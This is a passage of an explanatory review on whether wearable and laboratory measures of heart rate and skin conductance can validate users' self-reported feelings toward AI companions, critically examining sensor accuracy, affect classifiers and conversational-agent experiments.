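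With coherence this low, honest users will often seem to contradict their own bodies. The simplest kind of disagreement is a moment when a user's rating is above their own average while the reading is below it, or the reverse. If both follow a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of r, the share of such moments is:

share that disagree = arccos(r) / π

By this calculation, users' ratings disagree with the sensor 33% of the time at a correlation of .51, 40% at .32 and 48% at .07. Ratings chosen at random would disagree with it 50% of the time.

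Suppose that one rating in five is careless or invented, and that the honest ratings correlate with the bodily signal at .32. A disagreement between a rating and the signal then raises the probability that the rating is a bad one from 20% to about 24%, so it is very weak evidence.

Bodily signals and self-reports can disagree for several reasons. A woman whose AI companion tells her that it missed her might rate her arousal as 2 out of 9 while her heart rate rises by six beats a minute and her skin conductance by 1 µS. She may be embarrassed that a chatbot moved her, in which case her report is biased. An electrode may have slipped. Or the rating and the signals may both be right, and her heart sped up because she was typing a long reply.

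She may also have been excited without noticing. Her rating would then be a poor measure of her bodily state but could still accurately describe how she felt. The evaluator could call her answer wrong only by assuming that a person's bodily state determines what they feel.

The opposite disagreement also occurs, when a user reports a strong feeling but the recording is flat. This need not mean that either is wrong, because the body responds only weakly to many positive emotions. *Culture Moderates the Relationship Between Emotional Fit and Collective Aspects of Well-Being* describes a theory in which a fast, automatic system produces bodily responses, a slower, reflective system produces reports and deliberate behaviour, and the two are only weakly connected. If the theory is right, both kinds of disagreement would be normal.

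Theories of emotion differ on whether a mismatch between bodily signals and reported feelings needs explaining. Some theorists hold that one mechanism in the brain drives both feelings and bodily changes. If so, a mismatch suggests that something has interfered with one of them or with its measurement. If feelings and bodily changes are instead separate responses to a situation, a mismatch needs no special explanation. Mauss and colleagues argue that careful versions of both views predict loose agreement that varies with the person and the situation. The evidence fits that prediction, so neither view justifies an evaluator in treating a mismatch as a fault.

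When people's stress ratings and heart rates disagree, it can be hard to tell which measurement is wrong, even in a large study. In *Individual Differences in the Association Between Subjective Stress and Heart Rate*, Sommerfeldt, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) analysed data from 1,065 American adults who rested, did two stressful mental tasks and recovered after each. Participants rated their stress from 1 to 10 near the end of each phase. On average, they rated the second task as more stressful than the first (4.85 against 4.35), but their heart rate was lower during it (76.0 against 77.2 beats a minute). Their bodies may have got used to the tasks while they grew less patient, or they may have started to use the scale differently, and the averages can't show which.

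### What could show that a report is wrong

The same study has some of the best evidence that disagreement between heart rate and reported stress can reflect denial. Sommerfeldt and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures how much people cope with stress by refusing to believe that its cause is real. Heart rate followed reported stress less closely in people who scored higher, as one would expect if some of them were stressed and said they weren't. But this is a tendency across a thousand people, and it doesn't show which of them denied their stress or when.

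Before drawing a conclusion about a particular user, an evaluator would have to rule out mundane explanations by checking the electrodes, the motion sensor and what the user was typing. Asking a different question may also resolve the conflict between the signal and the self-report. Sommerfeldt and colleagues note that participants with a fast heart rate and a low stress rating may have been absorbed in the task, and might have said so if asked.

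The evaluator could then check how well the same user's reports and signals agree when there is no companion to protect, for instance while watching films. If they agree well there and diverge only when the user rates the companion, the rating is more likely to be biased. This comparison is imperfect because coherence may not be a fixed trait. *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* (Laulan, Millet and Rimmele, 2026) treats it mainly as a process that depends on the task. Among the 160 women in the 2023 study, the average correlation between pleasantness and conductance was .41 during a film and −.01 during a speech.

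Changing users' reason to misreport would provide stronger evidence. If users rate a companion less favourably once they learn that its makers will never see the answers, some of their earlier ratings were probably too kind. That evidence comes from the change in ratings, and the sensors could add only that users' bodies responded to the companion in much the same way under both conditions.

### People with depression or anxiety

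Bodily signals and self-reports may disagree more often among the people who most need a fair evaluation, such as those with depression or anxiety. Users of AI companions may include many such people, since Zhang and colleagues found lower wellbeing among those who used chatbots mainly for companionship.

In the stress study, participants' heart rate rose by about 1.3 beats a minute for each extra point of reported stress, judging from the average changes between rest and the tasks. The rise per point was about 0.25 beats smaller for every ten additional points on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms, and about 0.21 beats smaller for every ten additional points on an anxiety questionnaire. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how strongly each person's heart rate and stress ratings had reacted and recovered. So heart rate and reported stress still agreed to some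 extent in people with more symptoms, but less closely.

It is not clear why. Depression may make people less aware of their bodies, or poor awareness may make it harder for them to manage stress and so contribute to depression. The researchers measured coherence only once, so they can't tell which came first. Most participants had few symptoms, so the results may not hold for people with severe depression.

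In *Skin Conductance And Subjective Arousal In Anxiety, Depression, And Comorbidity*, Rosebrock, Hoxha and colleagues (2016) compared 35 people diagnosed with depression, 44 with anxiety disorders, 38 with both, and 29 healthy people. None of the patients was taking medication. Those with anxiety, alone or with depression, rated emotional pictures as more arousing than healthy people did, but their skin conductance did not respond more strongly. People with depression alone gave arousal ratings similar to those of healthy people.

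Anxiety may well make feelings more intense without making the palms sweat more, and the anxious participants had no obvious reason to exaggerate their reactions to a set of photographs. An evaluator who trusted the sensor over the rating might still conclude that they were exaggerating. The same mistake would be more serious with a companion, because an anxious user who says that a message upset them badly could have an unremarkable recording, and the evaluator would then dismiss the complaint of someone the companion had harmed.

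In the stress study, heart rate followed reported stress less closely in older people, but Wu (2020) found higher coherence in late life during sadness. An evaluator therefore can't set one normal level of agreement and treat any user below it as unreliable. A user's own level may also change. If a companion eased someone's depression over several months, their reports and heart rate might begin to agree more closely, and the evaluator could mistake the recovery for more honest reporting.

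## Can wearable sensors and machine learning read affect outside the laboratory?

Most of the studies described so far recorded people in a laboratory, with electrodes on their fingers, palms or chests. People talk to AI companions at home and on trains, where they are unlikely to wear more than a watch, wristband or ring. These devices give weaker and noisier signals, and researchers often use a classifier to infer how the wearer feels from them. An evaluator therefore needs to know how accurate the sensor is and how well a classifier can infer feelings from its signals.

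### Skin conductance at the wrist

Much of the evidence on wearable EDA comes from the Empatica E4, a research wristband with dry electrodes. Liu and Ning list 23 public datasets on stress and EDA released since 2018, and 18 of them include E4 recordings.

Milstein and Gordon (2020), in *Validating Measures of Electrodermal Activity and Heart Rate Variability*, tested the E4 wristband in a setting close to a companion chat. Thirty students rested and then talked in pairs, wearing the wristband and a laboratory device with electrodes on the palm. The E4 did not produce reliable EDA data. Three earlier comparisons they cite also found no resemblance between its EDA and laboratory recordings. *An ideographic study into physiology, alcohol craving and lapses* describes a slightly better result against finger electrodes, but the wristband's measure of the summed size of SCRs was valid only during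 strong, sustained stress.

Empatica discontinued the E4 in 2025. Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, tested its successor, the EmbracePlus, on 53 volunteers, who also wore a research device, the Shimmer3, with gel electrodes on the same wrist. The researchers shifted the two recordings by up to a second to find each person's best match, but the correlation still averaged only .30 and was negative in 7 of the 41 people with usable data. Average conductance was 0.61 µS on the EmbracePlus and 2.44 µS on the Shimmer3.

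Both devices registered a clear response when participants walked a plank high above a virtual city. During a timed colour-naming task, which participants rated as more stressful than a breathing exercise, the skin conductance level on the EmbracePlus rose, but the number and total size of its SCRs did not clearly increase. The EmbracePlus gives such low readings that many SCRs may fall below even the smallest commonly used threshold, 0.01 µS. Most messages from a companion are probably less stressful than the colour-naming task, so a wristband could easily miss the responses they cause.

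Both devices were on the wrist, so this comparison can't show how well either one matches readings from the palm. Peeters and colleagues note that sweating to cool the body may also affect readings at the wrist. Two wristbands can also agree because they share the same errors. *Standardized synchronization and validation pipeline for physiological biomarkers across multiple devices* reports correlations above .85 between the fast-changing parts of EDA recorded by the E4 and the EmbracePlus, but warns that the same movements may have disturbed both.

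One way around the problem is to move the electrodes. *A Dual In-Person and Remote Assessment Approach to Developing Digital End Points* describes a plan to attach the E4's electrodes to the fingers in a study of autism, because the researchers got better recordings there in their pilot. Finger electrodes are less practical for someone who is typing. A ring might be a compromise, and *State of the Art of Audio- and Video-Based Solutions for AAL* (2022) lists one designed to measure EDA, the Moodmetric. A ring sits closer to the usual recording site than a wristband, but each model would need to be compared separately with laboratory electrodes.

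### Optical pulse during talking and typing

Wrist sensors measure heart rate more accurately than they measure EDA. In Milstein and Gordon's study, the average time between beats was very similar on the E4 wristband and on electrocardiography (ECG), both at rest and in conversation. Correlations between the two methods' measurements of heart rate variability (HRV) were medium to high, but lower in conversation than at rest.

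Typing is a bigger problem. Milstein and Gordon cite an earlier experiment in which HRV from the E4 correlated with laboratory recordings at .97 to .98 when people were at rest, but only at .00 to .07 when they typed or walked slowly. An evaluator who used the E4 to measure HRV during a typed chat could be recording mostly hand movements.

Newer hardware has not removed the difficulty. *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements* (Brandebusemeyer, Georgi and Arnrich, 2026) describes an experiment by Sinichi and colleagues in which 40 people wore the EmbracePlus and three consumer devices. The EmbracePlus did no better than the consumer devices, and agreement with ECG was limited, especially during movement. According to *Machine Learning and Wearable Technology*, the maker of the EmbracePlus reports a pulse error of under 3 beats a minute at rest and under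 5 in daily activities. Errors of that size could hide a typical emotional response of about three beats, although averaging many readings would reduce random errors.

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues had twenty people wear finger sensors, an E4 and a Google Pixel Watch 2 during memory tasks, a sudden honk, slow breathing and jogging. All the devices detected the large differences between these conditions. They were less sensitive to differences between easy and hard versions of the memory task, which are closer in size to those an evaluator of AI companions would look for.

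### How much of the recording is lost

Even in a laboratory, Peeters and colleagues excluded 12 of their 53 volunteers because of bad signals, five from the EmbracePlus and seven from the Shimmer3. *Wrist-Worn Sensor Validation for Heart Rate Variability and Electrodermal Activity Detection*, a driving study, reports the loss of 3 of 17 recordings to technical faults.

In daily life, how much usable data is lost depends heavily on the signal. *An ideographic study* mentions a pilot in which eight people wore the E4 for a week. About 90% of the EDA data was free of artefacts (disturbances caused by movement or poor contact), while around 20% of the pulse data had unrealistic values. However, an EDA trace that looks clean can still be a poor measure of EDA at the palm, so the 90% figure is weaker evidence of data quality than it seems.

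Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues recorded 87 people for a week with a Fitbit prototype (*Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings*, 2025). The watch could not measure heart rate in 9.8% of minutes or heart rate variability in 38.9%. Sakimura, Nagaya and colleagues discarded almost half of their recordings as too noisy, even though their system recorded only after a person had been still for 50 seconds (*Long-Term Variability in Physiological-Arousal Relationships for Robust Emotion Estimation*, 2025).

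The minutes lost from a recording also differ from the minutes that remain. People move when they laugh, gesture or type fast, so movement is most likely to spoil the recording when a conversation is lively. Averaging the remaining minutes may make the conversation look calmer than it was.

### How an affect classifier learns

To build a classifier, researchers usually record people while they watch films or do tasks, and ask them to rate their valence and arousal after each one. They cut the recordings into short windows and calculate features for each window, such as average heart rate or the number of SCRs. They then divide the ratings into two classes, high and low, and train a program to predict the class from the features.

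Splitting ratings into high and low discards information. If the dividing line on a nine-point arousal scale is 5, ratings of 4.9 and 5.1 are in different classes, while 5.1 and 9 are in the same one. A classifier that separates high from low well may therefore be unable to tell a user's mild pleasure from delight.

Researchers also have to test the program on people it wasn't trained on. Segments of one person's recordings look alike because they come from the same skin and heart, so a program can score well by recognising the person. The usual safeguard is to train on everyone except one participant, test on that participant, and repeat for each participant. Liu and Ning cite an emotion dataset on which accuracy for people in the training data and for new people differed by 21.6 percentage points with the same features and classifier.

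Information about the test data can leak into training in other ways. Liu and Ning found such leaks in at least four of the 22 EDA studies they reviewed. In one, the researchers used the labels of all the data, including the test cases, to prepare the measurements, and reported an accuracy of 100%.

### Scores and their baselines

Accuracy means little unless we know what a program could score by ignoring the sensor. The popular WESAD dataset contains recordings of 15 people who read, watched funny clips, meditated and took a stress test with a speech and mental arithmetic. In Liu and Ning's version, 1,147 of the 1,473 recording windows are not stressful, so a program that always answered "not stressed" would be right 78% of the time. An accuracy of 85% on WESAD is a modest improvement over that.

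Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FEEL*, compared 16 kinds of model on 19 datasets of EDA and optical pulse recordings. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of "high" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of high cases the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the best score on six of the datasets, using either signal or both.

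| Dataset | Situation | Source of labels | Best F1, arousal | Best F1, valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | Stress test, funny clips, meditation | The task | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| ForDigitStress | Online job interviews | Trained observers | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| EmoWear | Film clips | Self-report | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CASE | Film clips | Self-report | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Dapper | Five days of daily life | Self-report | 0.81 | 0.94 |
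| LAUREATE | Thirteen weeks at university | Self-report | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The unpleasant part of WESAD was a stress test in which people had to speak and do arithmetic. A classifier could therefore get valence right by detecting effort, so the near-perfect valence score doesn't show that the sensors can detect pleasantness. Scores were much lower when people only watched films and rated their own feelings.

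The daily-life scores are hard to interpret because Singh and colleagues' main results don't include a chance level. If F1 is calculated for the "high" class, a program that always predicts "high" scores 0.67 when half of the cases are high and 0.95 when 90% are. A score of 0.94 for Dapper would be unremarkable if nearly all of its participants' reports were pleasant. The table also shows the best-scoring of many models on each dataset, and choosing a model by its test score makes results look better than they would be on new data.

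Hagos, Aryal and Burge (2026) report a stronger result on one of these datasets, EmoWear, in *From Stress to Affect*. They split the ratings at the median, so guessing would be right about half the time, and tested every model on people whose data it hadn't been trained on. Their best model predicted 91.8% of arousal labels and 90.0% of valence labels correctly. It used data from a chest strap as well as a wristband, including breathing and movement.

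That is far above chance, and it suggests that higher scores than Singh and colleagues' are possible. But the people held out for testing watched the same films as the people in the training data. If viewers tend to hold their breath or shift in their seats at the same scenes, a program could recognise the clip and give the rating that most people gave it. It couldn't do this with a companion, which writes something different to every user. Hagos and colleagues also reduced every signal to four readings a second, which is too few to time heartbeats precisely, so the result may depend largely on slow changes, breathing and movement.

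### New people, devices and situations

A classifier can fail on new data because people's bodies differ, because a new device gives different readings for the same skin, or because the signal has different causes in the new situation. Liu and Ning measured the combined effect with five datasets, scoring models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the WESAD dataset, a model scored 0.74 when trained on other people in WESAD, but 0.20 when trained on the other four datasets. On a dataset of real driving, the score fell only from 0.42 to 0.33.

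The easiest dataset therefore had the largest fall, probably because a tightly controlled experiment offers clues that are absent elsewhere. One model trained on memory tasks labelled 95% of WESAD's stressful windows as stress, but also 97% of the non-stressful ones. It had ranked the windows fairly well, so changing its cutoff might have corrected much of the error, but an evaluator would need labelled examples from the new setting to choose the cutoff.

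Singh and colleagues found that models trained on daily-life data reached an F1 of 0.79 on laboratory datasets, but no more than 0.49 on other daily-life datasets. People's states may be easier to separate in a laboratory because it is more uniform than daily life. The 0.79 is also the best result from several models, again reported without a chance level. Models trained on E4 data did much worse on data from some laboratory devices, with an F1 as low as 0.45.

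Extra training on data from the new setting can recover most of the lost performance. When Liu and Ning gave a model trained on four datasets some labelled data from other people in the fifth, its average score rose from 0.22 to 0.41, the same as for a model trained only within that dataset. To do this for an AI companion, an evaluator would have to collect ratings from companion users, which are the same reports the evaluator wants to check.

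The link between body and feeling may also change within one person. Sakimura and colleagues followed 24 Japanese office workers for two periods of about three months, one in winter and one in spring and early summer. Only six had enough usable moments of both high and low arousal to analyse. Models trained on data from a person's first period were right 77.1% of the time in that period and 71.6% in the second.

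Most of that 5.5-point fall may not be due to a changing link, because models trained on the second period itself scored only 73.1% there. Change over time would then account for about 1.5 points. A more serious concern is that the models had learned little to begin with. The researchers also measured how often a model gives a higher score to a random high-arousal moment than to a random low-arousal one, which is 50% by chance. The figure was 58.6% in the first period and 54.8% when the first-period model was tested on the second. Heart rate was the steadiest predictor, and the minimum level of EDA was the least steady, perhaps because of the weather.

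### A week of ordinary life

Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues' Fitbit study is a more demanding test because it covers ordinary days and reports a proper baseline. The researchers and participants all worked for Google, which paid for the study. The researchers trained a classifier on 45 people who took a stress test over video, then used it on 87 people in daily life. Participants answered five to seven prompts a day about how stressed they had felt, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or above as stress.

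The classifier was right for 85% of minutes. But judging from the published figures, only about 14% of those minutes were stressful, so a program that always predicted "not stressed" would have been right about 86% of the time. The classifier found 47% of the stressful minutes, and 47% of the minutes it flagged were stressful.

Balanced accuracy, which corrects for the imbalance by averaging the success rates for stressful and calm minutes, was 69%. When the researchers shuffled the flagged episodes randomly through each day, it was still 63%. This chance level was above 50% because they counted a whole stressful episode as found if the classifier flagged anything within ten minutes of it. The sensors did carry information about reported stress, and luck is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.001), but the gain over chance was only six percentage points. The study tested stress, which usually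 involves strong arousal, and did not try to tell pleasant moments from unpleasant ones.

Cleaner signals do not necessarily improve classification. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification*, trained a program to remove artefacts from EDA. On 43 recordings that experts had corrected by hand, it reduced the error in damaged stretches by 17.8%. They then applied it to recordings of 11 people whose balance was disturbed in virtual reality, and tested whether five classifiers could distinguish the seconds after a disturbance from the seconds before. Cleaning changed balanced accuracy by between −1.35 and +0.93 percentage points, and no classifier clearly improved.

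Part of the reason is that the cleaning added small bumps that looked like SCRs. Detection of real SCRs got worse in all 43 expert-corrected recordings. The balance recordings were also fairly clean already, with artefacts in an estimated 4.6% of the data, so noisier recordings from home might benefit more, and the task was not about emotion. Still, the result is a good reason to compare cleaned and raw data on the decision they will be used to make. Only 2 of the 13 applied studies that Chai and colleagues reviewed had done this.

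### Checking self-report with a classifier trained on self-report

If a classifier worked well in people's homes, an evaluator could run it during a chat and compare its output with the user's rating. But a classifier trained on self-reports also learns their biases, so it can't be a fully independent check.

For example, suppose that users enjoy half of their minutes with a companion but report enjoying 80% of them out of loyalty, and that the signals carry no information about valence. A classifier trained on these reports would do best by always answering "pleasant". It would match the reports 80% of the time, and the evaluator might take this as physiological confirmation of them, even though the classifier made no use of the signals and was right about only half of the minutes.

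Careless mistakes in users' ratings do less harm than bias that users share. If users sometimes press the wrong button in either direction, the errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, and a classifier can still learn a real link between the sensor signals and how users feel. It may then be right in some cases where the user's answer was wrong, so the circularity is only partial. But loyalty, politeness and the wish to please a researcher all push ratings the same way, so the errors they cause don't cancel out.

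One reply is that researchers could train the classifier on reports from people who rated films and had no AI companion, then apply it to companion users. Loyalty to a companion couldn't have biased those ratings. If the classifier then found less pleasure than the companion users reported, the evaluator couldn't explain the gap by saying the classifier had copied the users' bias.

This helps with biases specific to companions, but it doesn't remove habits that people bring to every questionnaire, such as reporting what they think they should feel. It also makes the classifier less accurate, as the fall from 0.74 to 0.20 on WESAD shows, so a disagreement between the classifier and the users could just mean that the classifier doesn't work on conversations. Retraining it on companion users' ratings would make it more accurate but would also bring back their bias.

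Other ways of labelling emotion only partly avoid self-report. Researchers can label a film by the feeling it is meant to produce, but in Singh and colleagues' comparison, models trained on such labels reached an F1 score of at most 0.63 when predicting the feelings people reported. Trained observers can also supply labels, but in these datasets they also drew on participants' self-reports.

Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues used a third method, labelling minutes of the video test as "stress" when the signals showed a typical pattern of bodily arousal. This kept self-report out of the training labels, but the classifier therefore learned to detect bodily arousal, whatever the person felt. Only the comparison with users' reports could show whether that arousal was related to stress.

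Even those reports depended partly on the sensors. An earlier detection program, based on heart rate and HRV, triggered some of the prompts. Participants also received a daily email listing the times when their EDA had risen, and had to attribute each rise to heat or exertion, humidity, stress or an unknown cause. Someone who learns that their body reacted at 3 p.m. may conclude that they were stressed. Similarly, if an evaluator showed users their own recordings before asking about a companion, the users' answers could be swayed to match the recordings.

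## What have studies recorded while people talked with artificial agents?

Several research teams have recorded heart rate or EDA while people talked with a chatbot, an animated character or a voice assistant. Some compared two versions of an agent, and others compared an agent with a human. Their results are more relevant to AI companions than those from studies of pictures and films, because the participants were having a conversation. But many of the agents followed a script or were secretly controlled by a person, and participants had usually just met them.

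### A digital human with an emotional voice

In one of the larger experiments, held in Auckland in 2019, Loveys, Sagar and colleagues had 198 adults talk for 15 minutes with Holly, an animated young woman on a laptop screen (*Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human on Loneliness*, 2021). Holly and the participant both answered 28 increasingly personal questions, from their names to the last time they had felt lonely. The researchers had written Holly's answers in advance, so she was much less flexible than a current chatbot.

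Each participant talked with one of six versions of Holly, chosen at random. She had an emotional face, a neutral face or no face (a black screen), and either an emotional or a neutral voice. She said the same words in every version. Participants wore an Empatica E4 wristband during the conversation, then rated Holly and their own feelings. The table shows the average results for the two voices.

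| Measure | Emotional voice | Neutral voice | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA (µS) | 3.07 | 1.71 | +0.33 |
| How caring Holly seemed (out of 50) | 29.45 | 27.42 | +0.30 |
| How supported the participant felt (out of 100) | 59.23 | 65.77 | −0.34 |

The emotional voice raised EDA and made Holly seem more caring, but people felt less supported by her. All three differences were about a third of a standard deviation. Because the two ratings moved in opposite directions, an evaluator with only the EDA data could not have told whether the emotional voice was an improvement. Loveys and colleagues suggest that people felt less supported because Holly's emotion matched her own lines rather than what they had told her.

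The voice had no clear effect on heart rate, or on how stressed or lonely people said they felt. Men's stress ratings averaged 17.55 out of 100 after talking to the black screen and 34.36 after the neutral face, while women's averaged 35.00 after the black screen. Heart rate, skin temperature and EDA did not show these differences. The sensor figures were averages over the whole conversation, and people rated their stress afterwards, so a brief reaction near the end could have affected only the ratings.

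The standardised difference in EDA comes from dividing the gap between the averages by the typical standard deviation of the two groups, which were 5.38 and 2.13 µS:

(3.07 − 1.71) / √((5.38² + 2.13²) / 2) = 1.36 / 4.09 = 0.33

If the readings followed bell curves of equal width, a random person who heard the emotional voice would have higher EDA than a random person who heard the neutral one about 59% of the time. But the readings look heavily skewed. A bell curve with an average of 3.07 µS and a standard deviation of 5.38 µS would put about 28% of readings below zero, and skin conductance cannot be negative. A few people in the emotional-voice group probably had very high readings.

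Those few people could account for the whole effect. The sensor analysis covered 170 participants, or about 85 for each voice. In a group of 85, four people with an extra 29 µS each would raise the average by 1.36 µS. The researchers used bootstrapping, a resampling method, for data that were not bell-shaped, but it does not stop a few extreme readings from dominating an average. Comparing medians would have been more informative.

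A baseline would have helped too. Loveys and colleagues averaged EDA over the conversation without subtracting each person's level beforehand, so people with high readings may have reacted to the voice or may already have had high EDA. Random assignment balances such differences between groups only on average. Participants were already wearing the wristband while they filled in a questionnaire before the chat, and those readings might have supplied a rough baseline.

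The findings also call for caution because the researchers lost 25 of 195 sensor files to processing errors, and Milstein and Gordon found the E4's EDA data unreliable during conversation. The researchers tested seven effects on each of eight outcomes, and about three of those 56 tests would have reached statistical significance by chance if nothing had any effect. Seven tests did, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, but the result for voice and EDA (p = 0.03) was not among the strongest.

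Men had higher EDA than women overall (3.19 against 1.59 µS), and people who heard the emotional voice had higher EDA than those who heard the neutral one. The researchers found no interaction between gender and voice, so there was no clear sign that the voice affected men and women differently. The abstract nevertheless describes the rise in EDA as an effect on men, which the detailed results do not support.

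Sagar was also chief executive of Soul Machines, whose engineers helped build Holly. The company paid Loveys a doctoral stipend, hired one of the other authors as a consultant and employed another as an engineer. Some findings were unfavorable to an animated face with an emotional voice, so these ties are less likely to have shaped the results, but an independent replication would still be valuable.

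### Coaches and characters designed to seem warm

In *Physiological Responses to Affective Virtual Coach Design*, Wei, El Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 120 people with a fear of heights to meet a therapeutic coach through a virtual-reality headset. For about four minutes, the coach explained how such fears work and asked participants about their own. The researchers randomly varied whether her face was warm or neutral and whether she nodded. Before the meeting, they recorded each person's physiological signals at rest for five minutes, and they expressed every signal as a percentage of that baseline.

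The warm face increased the average size of people's SCRs (p = 0.043). It had no clear effect on the number of SCRs, SCL, heart rate or RMSSD. The abstract gives the effect size as 0.574, which would mean that the coach's expression accounted for more than half of the relevant variation in SCR size. The detailed results give 0.040, or 4%, and the reported test statistic of 4.207, with 104 degrees of freedom, confirms the smaller figure:

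4.207 / (4.207 + 104) = 0.039

Even this small effect may be due to chance. The researchers tested how the face, the nods and their combination affected six bodily measures during the conversation with the coach. One of these 18 tests gave a significant result, which is about as many as we would expect by chance.

Wei and colleagues also compared the signals with ratings. People whose SCL had risen more tended to report a better working relationship with the coach (a correlation of .28), and people whose heart rate had risen more tended to expect more benefit from the treatment (.36). But the size of SCRs, the only measure the warm face had changed, was not clearly related to any rating. These correlations compare different people, so they do not show whether one person's signals would rise when that person felt closer to the coach.

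The researchers offer two explanations for the larger skin conductance responses. People may have enjoyed meeting a friendly character, or the extra animation may have held their attention. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because they did not ask participants how pleasant the conversation felt.

In the second half of the experiment, participants walked along a high virtual walkway. Their median RMSSD rose from 94% of its resting value while they were with the coach to 105% on the walkway. Researchers often treat a high RMSSD as a sign of relaxation, so an evaluator who looked only at this measure might conclude that people who feared heights were more relaxed on the walkway than in a quiet chat. The switch from talking to walking probably contributed a lot to the rise. The abstract also reports that the warm face raised heart rate variability during the walk, but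 this refers to the ratio of slow to fast variation, which Quigley and colleagues advise against using, and RMSSD did not clearly change.

Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Empathetic Conversational Agents*, found more agreement between signals and ratings. Their 23 participants, students and staff at the University of Auckland, each talked with two digital humans that had the same face and voice. The conversations were about eight emotional pictures. One agent gave neutral replies and showed no expression while the person talked. The other tried to detect the person's emotion from brain activity, pulse and EDA, mirrored it on its own face, and chose a sympathetic reply.

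Participants had larger SCRs, higher RMSSD and slightly slower heart rates with the empathetic agent than with the neutral one. They also rated her as more empathetic, 82% reported more rapport with her, and 86% liked her more. Because each person met both agents, physiological differences between participants are a less likely explanation for these results than in the experiment with Holly.

These bodily changes have more than one possible explanation. Saffaryazdi and colleagues suggest that the larger SCRs reflected enjoyment and engagement, and the higher heart rate variability better control of emotions. But some participants said afterwards that the empathetic agent had made them nervous, and one called it "realistic but weird". Nervousness would also produce larger SCRs. If the empathetic agent's replies were longer, participants would have spent more time listening and less time speaking,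 which could have changed their breathing and therefore their heart rate variability.

The agent was not very good at reading emotions either. Its combined guess about whether arousal was high or low matched participants' own ratings 69.1% of the time, but its guess about valence, or whether they felt good or bad, matched only 57.3% of the time. EDA alone matched the valence ratings 52.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most participants preferred this agent even though it was often wrong about valence, and they may just have liked its livelier face and kinder words.

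A further complication in this experiment is that the signals helped to control the agent. A jump in someone's skin conductance could make the agent look frightened or delighted, and the person might then react to her expression. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people had spoken conversations in virtual reality with a chatbot based on a language model. Before the third conversation, they learned that the headset would send their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot. The study was about persuasion, but a companion that adapted to its user's heart rate would raise the same difficulty for an evaluator. Heart rate would then influence the conversation as well as respond to it, and users who knew about the sensing might react to being monitored.

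Physiological signals and ratings can also differ when an agent offers comfort. Wei and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Kothgassner and colleagues in which support from a virtual human before a stressful task led to a lower heart rate. In a 2023 experiment by Stallmann and colleagues, people said they felt better after a virtual agent supported them, but their heart rate variability and SCL did not change. An evaluator who trusted the sensor data over the participants' reports would call the second agent useless, although it had done what a supportive agent is meant to do.

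### Talking to an agent compared with sitting still

In *Measuring Physiological Markers of Stress During Conversational Agent Interactions*, Datar, Ferland and colleagues (2021) expected talking with an agent to be mildly stressful in itself. They had 21 students wear an E4 while they walked, prepared and delivered a speech for a mock job interview, and then talked with a voice assistant for about nine minutes. The assistant asked about their schedules and whether they expected any stressful events. A hidden person controlled the assistant, which spoke in a synthetic voice.

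Only ten of the students had a rest period at the start. The table gives their average heart rate in each stage and the average of their highest EDA readings.

| Stage | Heart rate (beats a minute) | Highest EDA (µS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 82.31 | 2.64 |
| Preparing the speech | 84.38 | 2.95 |
| Giving the speech | 86.38 | 4.51 |
| Talking with the assistant | 81.15 | 4.46 |

Datar and colleagues concluded that the students did not seem to find the assistant stressful. Heart rate fits that conclusion, since it was slightly lower than at rest. EDA does not fit it well, because the average peak was 69% higher than at rest and almost as high as during the speech. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with ten people this is weak evidence of no difference. The researchers estimated that they would have needed at least 28 participants to detect differences of this size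 in EDA and 85 to detect them in heart rate.

The high EDA doesn't show that the assistant was stressful either. The students always gave the speech right before the conversation, so part of their skin conductance may have been left over from it. A longer recording also has more chances for a high peak, and the conversation lasted nine minutes, compared with five for the rest period and three for the speech.

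The researchers also point out that heart rate at rest and heart rate with the assistant had a rank correlation of .97. This shows only that people stayed in nearly the same order, from the slowest heart rate to the fastest. The correlation would have been just as high if everyone's heart rate had been 20 beats a minute higher with the assistant.

They then used the conversation as a substitute baseline for all 21 students and found that heart rate was 7.9 beats a minute higher during the speech. This is good evidence that giving the speech was more arousing than talking with the assistant. It can't show that talking with the assistant was as restful as sitting quietly, because using the conversation as a baseline assumes that it was.

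Datar and colleagues also hoped to measure heart rate variability, but gave up because the usable stretches of data from the conversation averaged only 8.5 seconds. In surveys, students often described the assistant as robotic, friendly or polite. The researchers compared the physiological signals with those from other tasks, not with ratings of stress, so the experiment can't show whether the signals matched self-reported stress.

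A low heart rate during a chat is also ambiguous outside the laboratory. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study with smart rings, found that heart rate was lower during conversations with a chatbot, but the researchers did not attribute the difference to the chatbot.

### Chatbots compared with people

Three recent experiments compared AI with human conversation partners, and each gave a different answer about which one activates the body more.

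For the 2025 preprint *Moods, Bots, and Bodies*, researchers in Singapore had 30 students brainstorm for 25 minutes with either a human teacher or a chatbot while wearing an EmbracePlus wristband. Mood improved in both groups, but positive mood rose more with the teacher, and the chatbot group reported more stress and discouragement than before. The chatbot group also had greater cumulative activation of the heart and circulation. Students with a higher cumulative pulse tended to report more negative moods.

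The cumulative measure, the area under the curve, adds up the signal over the whole session. Over 25 minutes, a heart beating 80 times a minute beats 2,000 times, while one beating 72 times a minute beats 1,800 times. Unless researchers subtract each person's resting level, a student with a naturally fast heart will score higher whoever they talk to. In this experiment, the signals changed over time in a similar way in both groups, as would be expected if the chatbot group had simply started at a higher level. With about 15 students in each group, a higher starting level could easily occur by chance.

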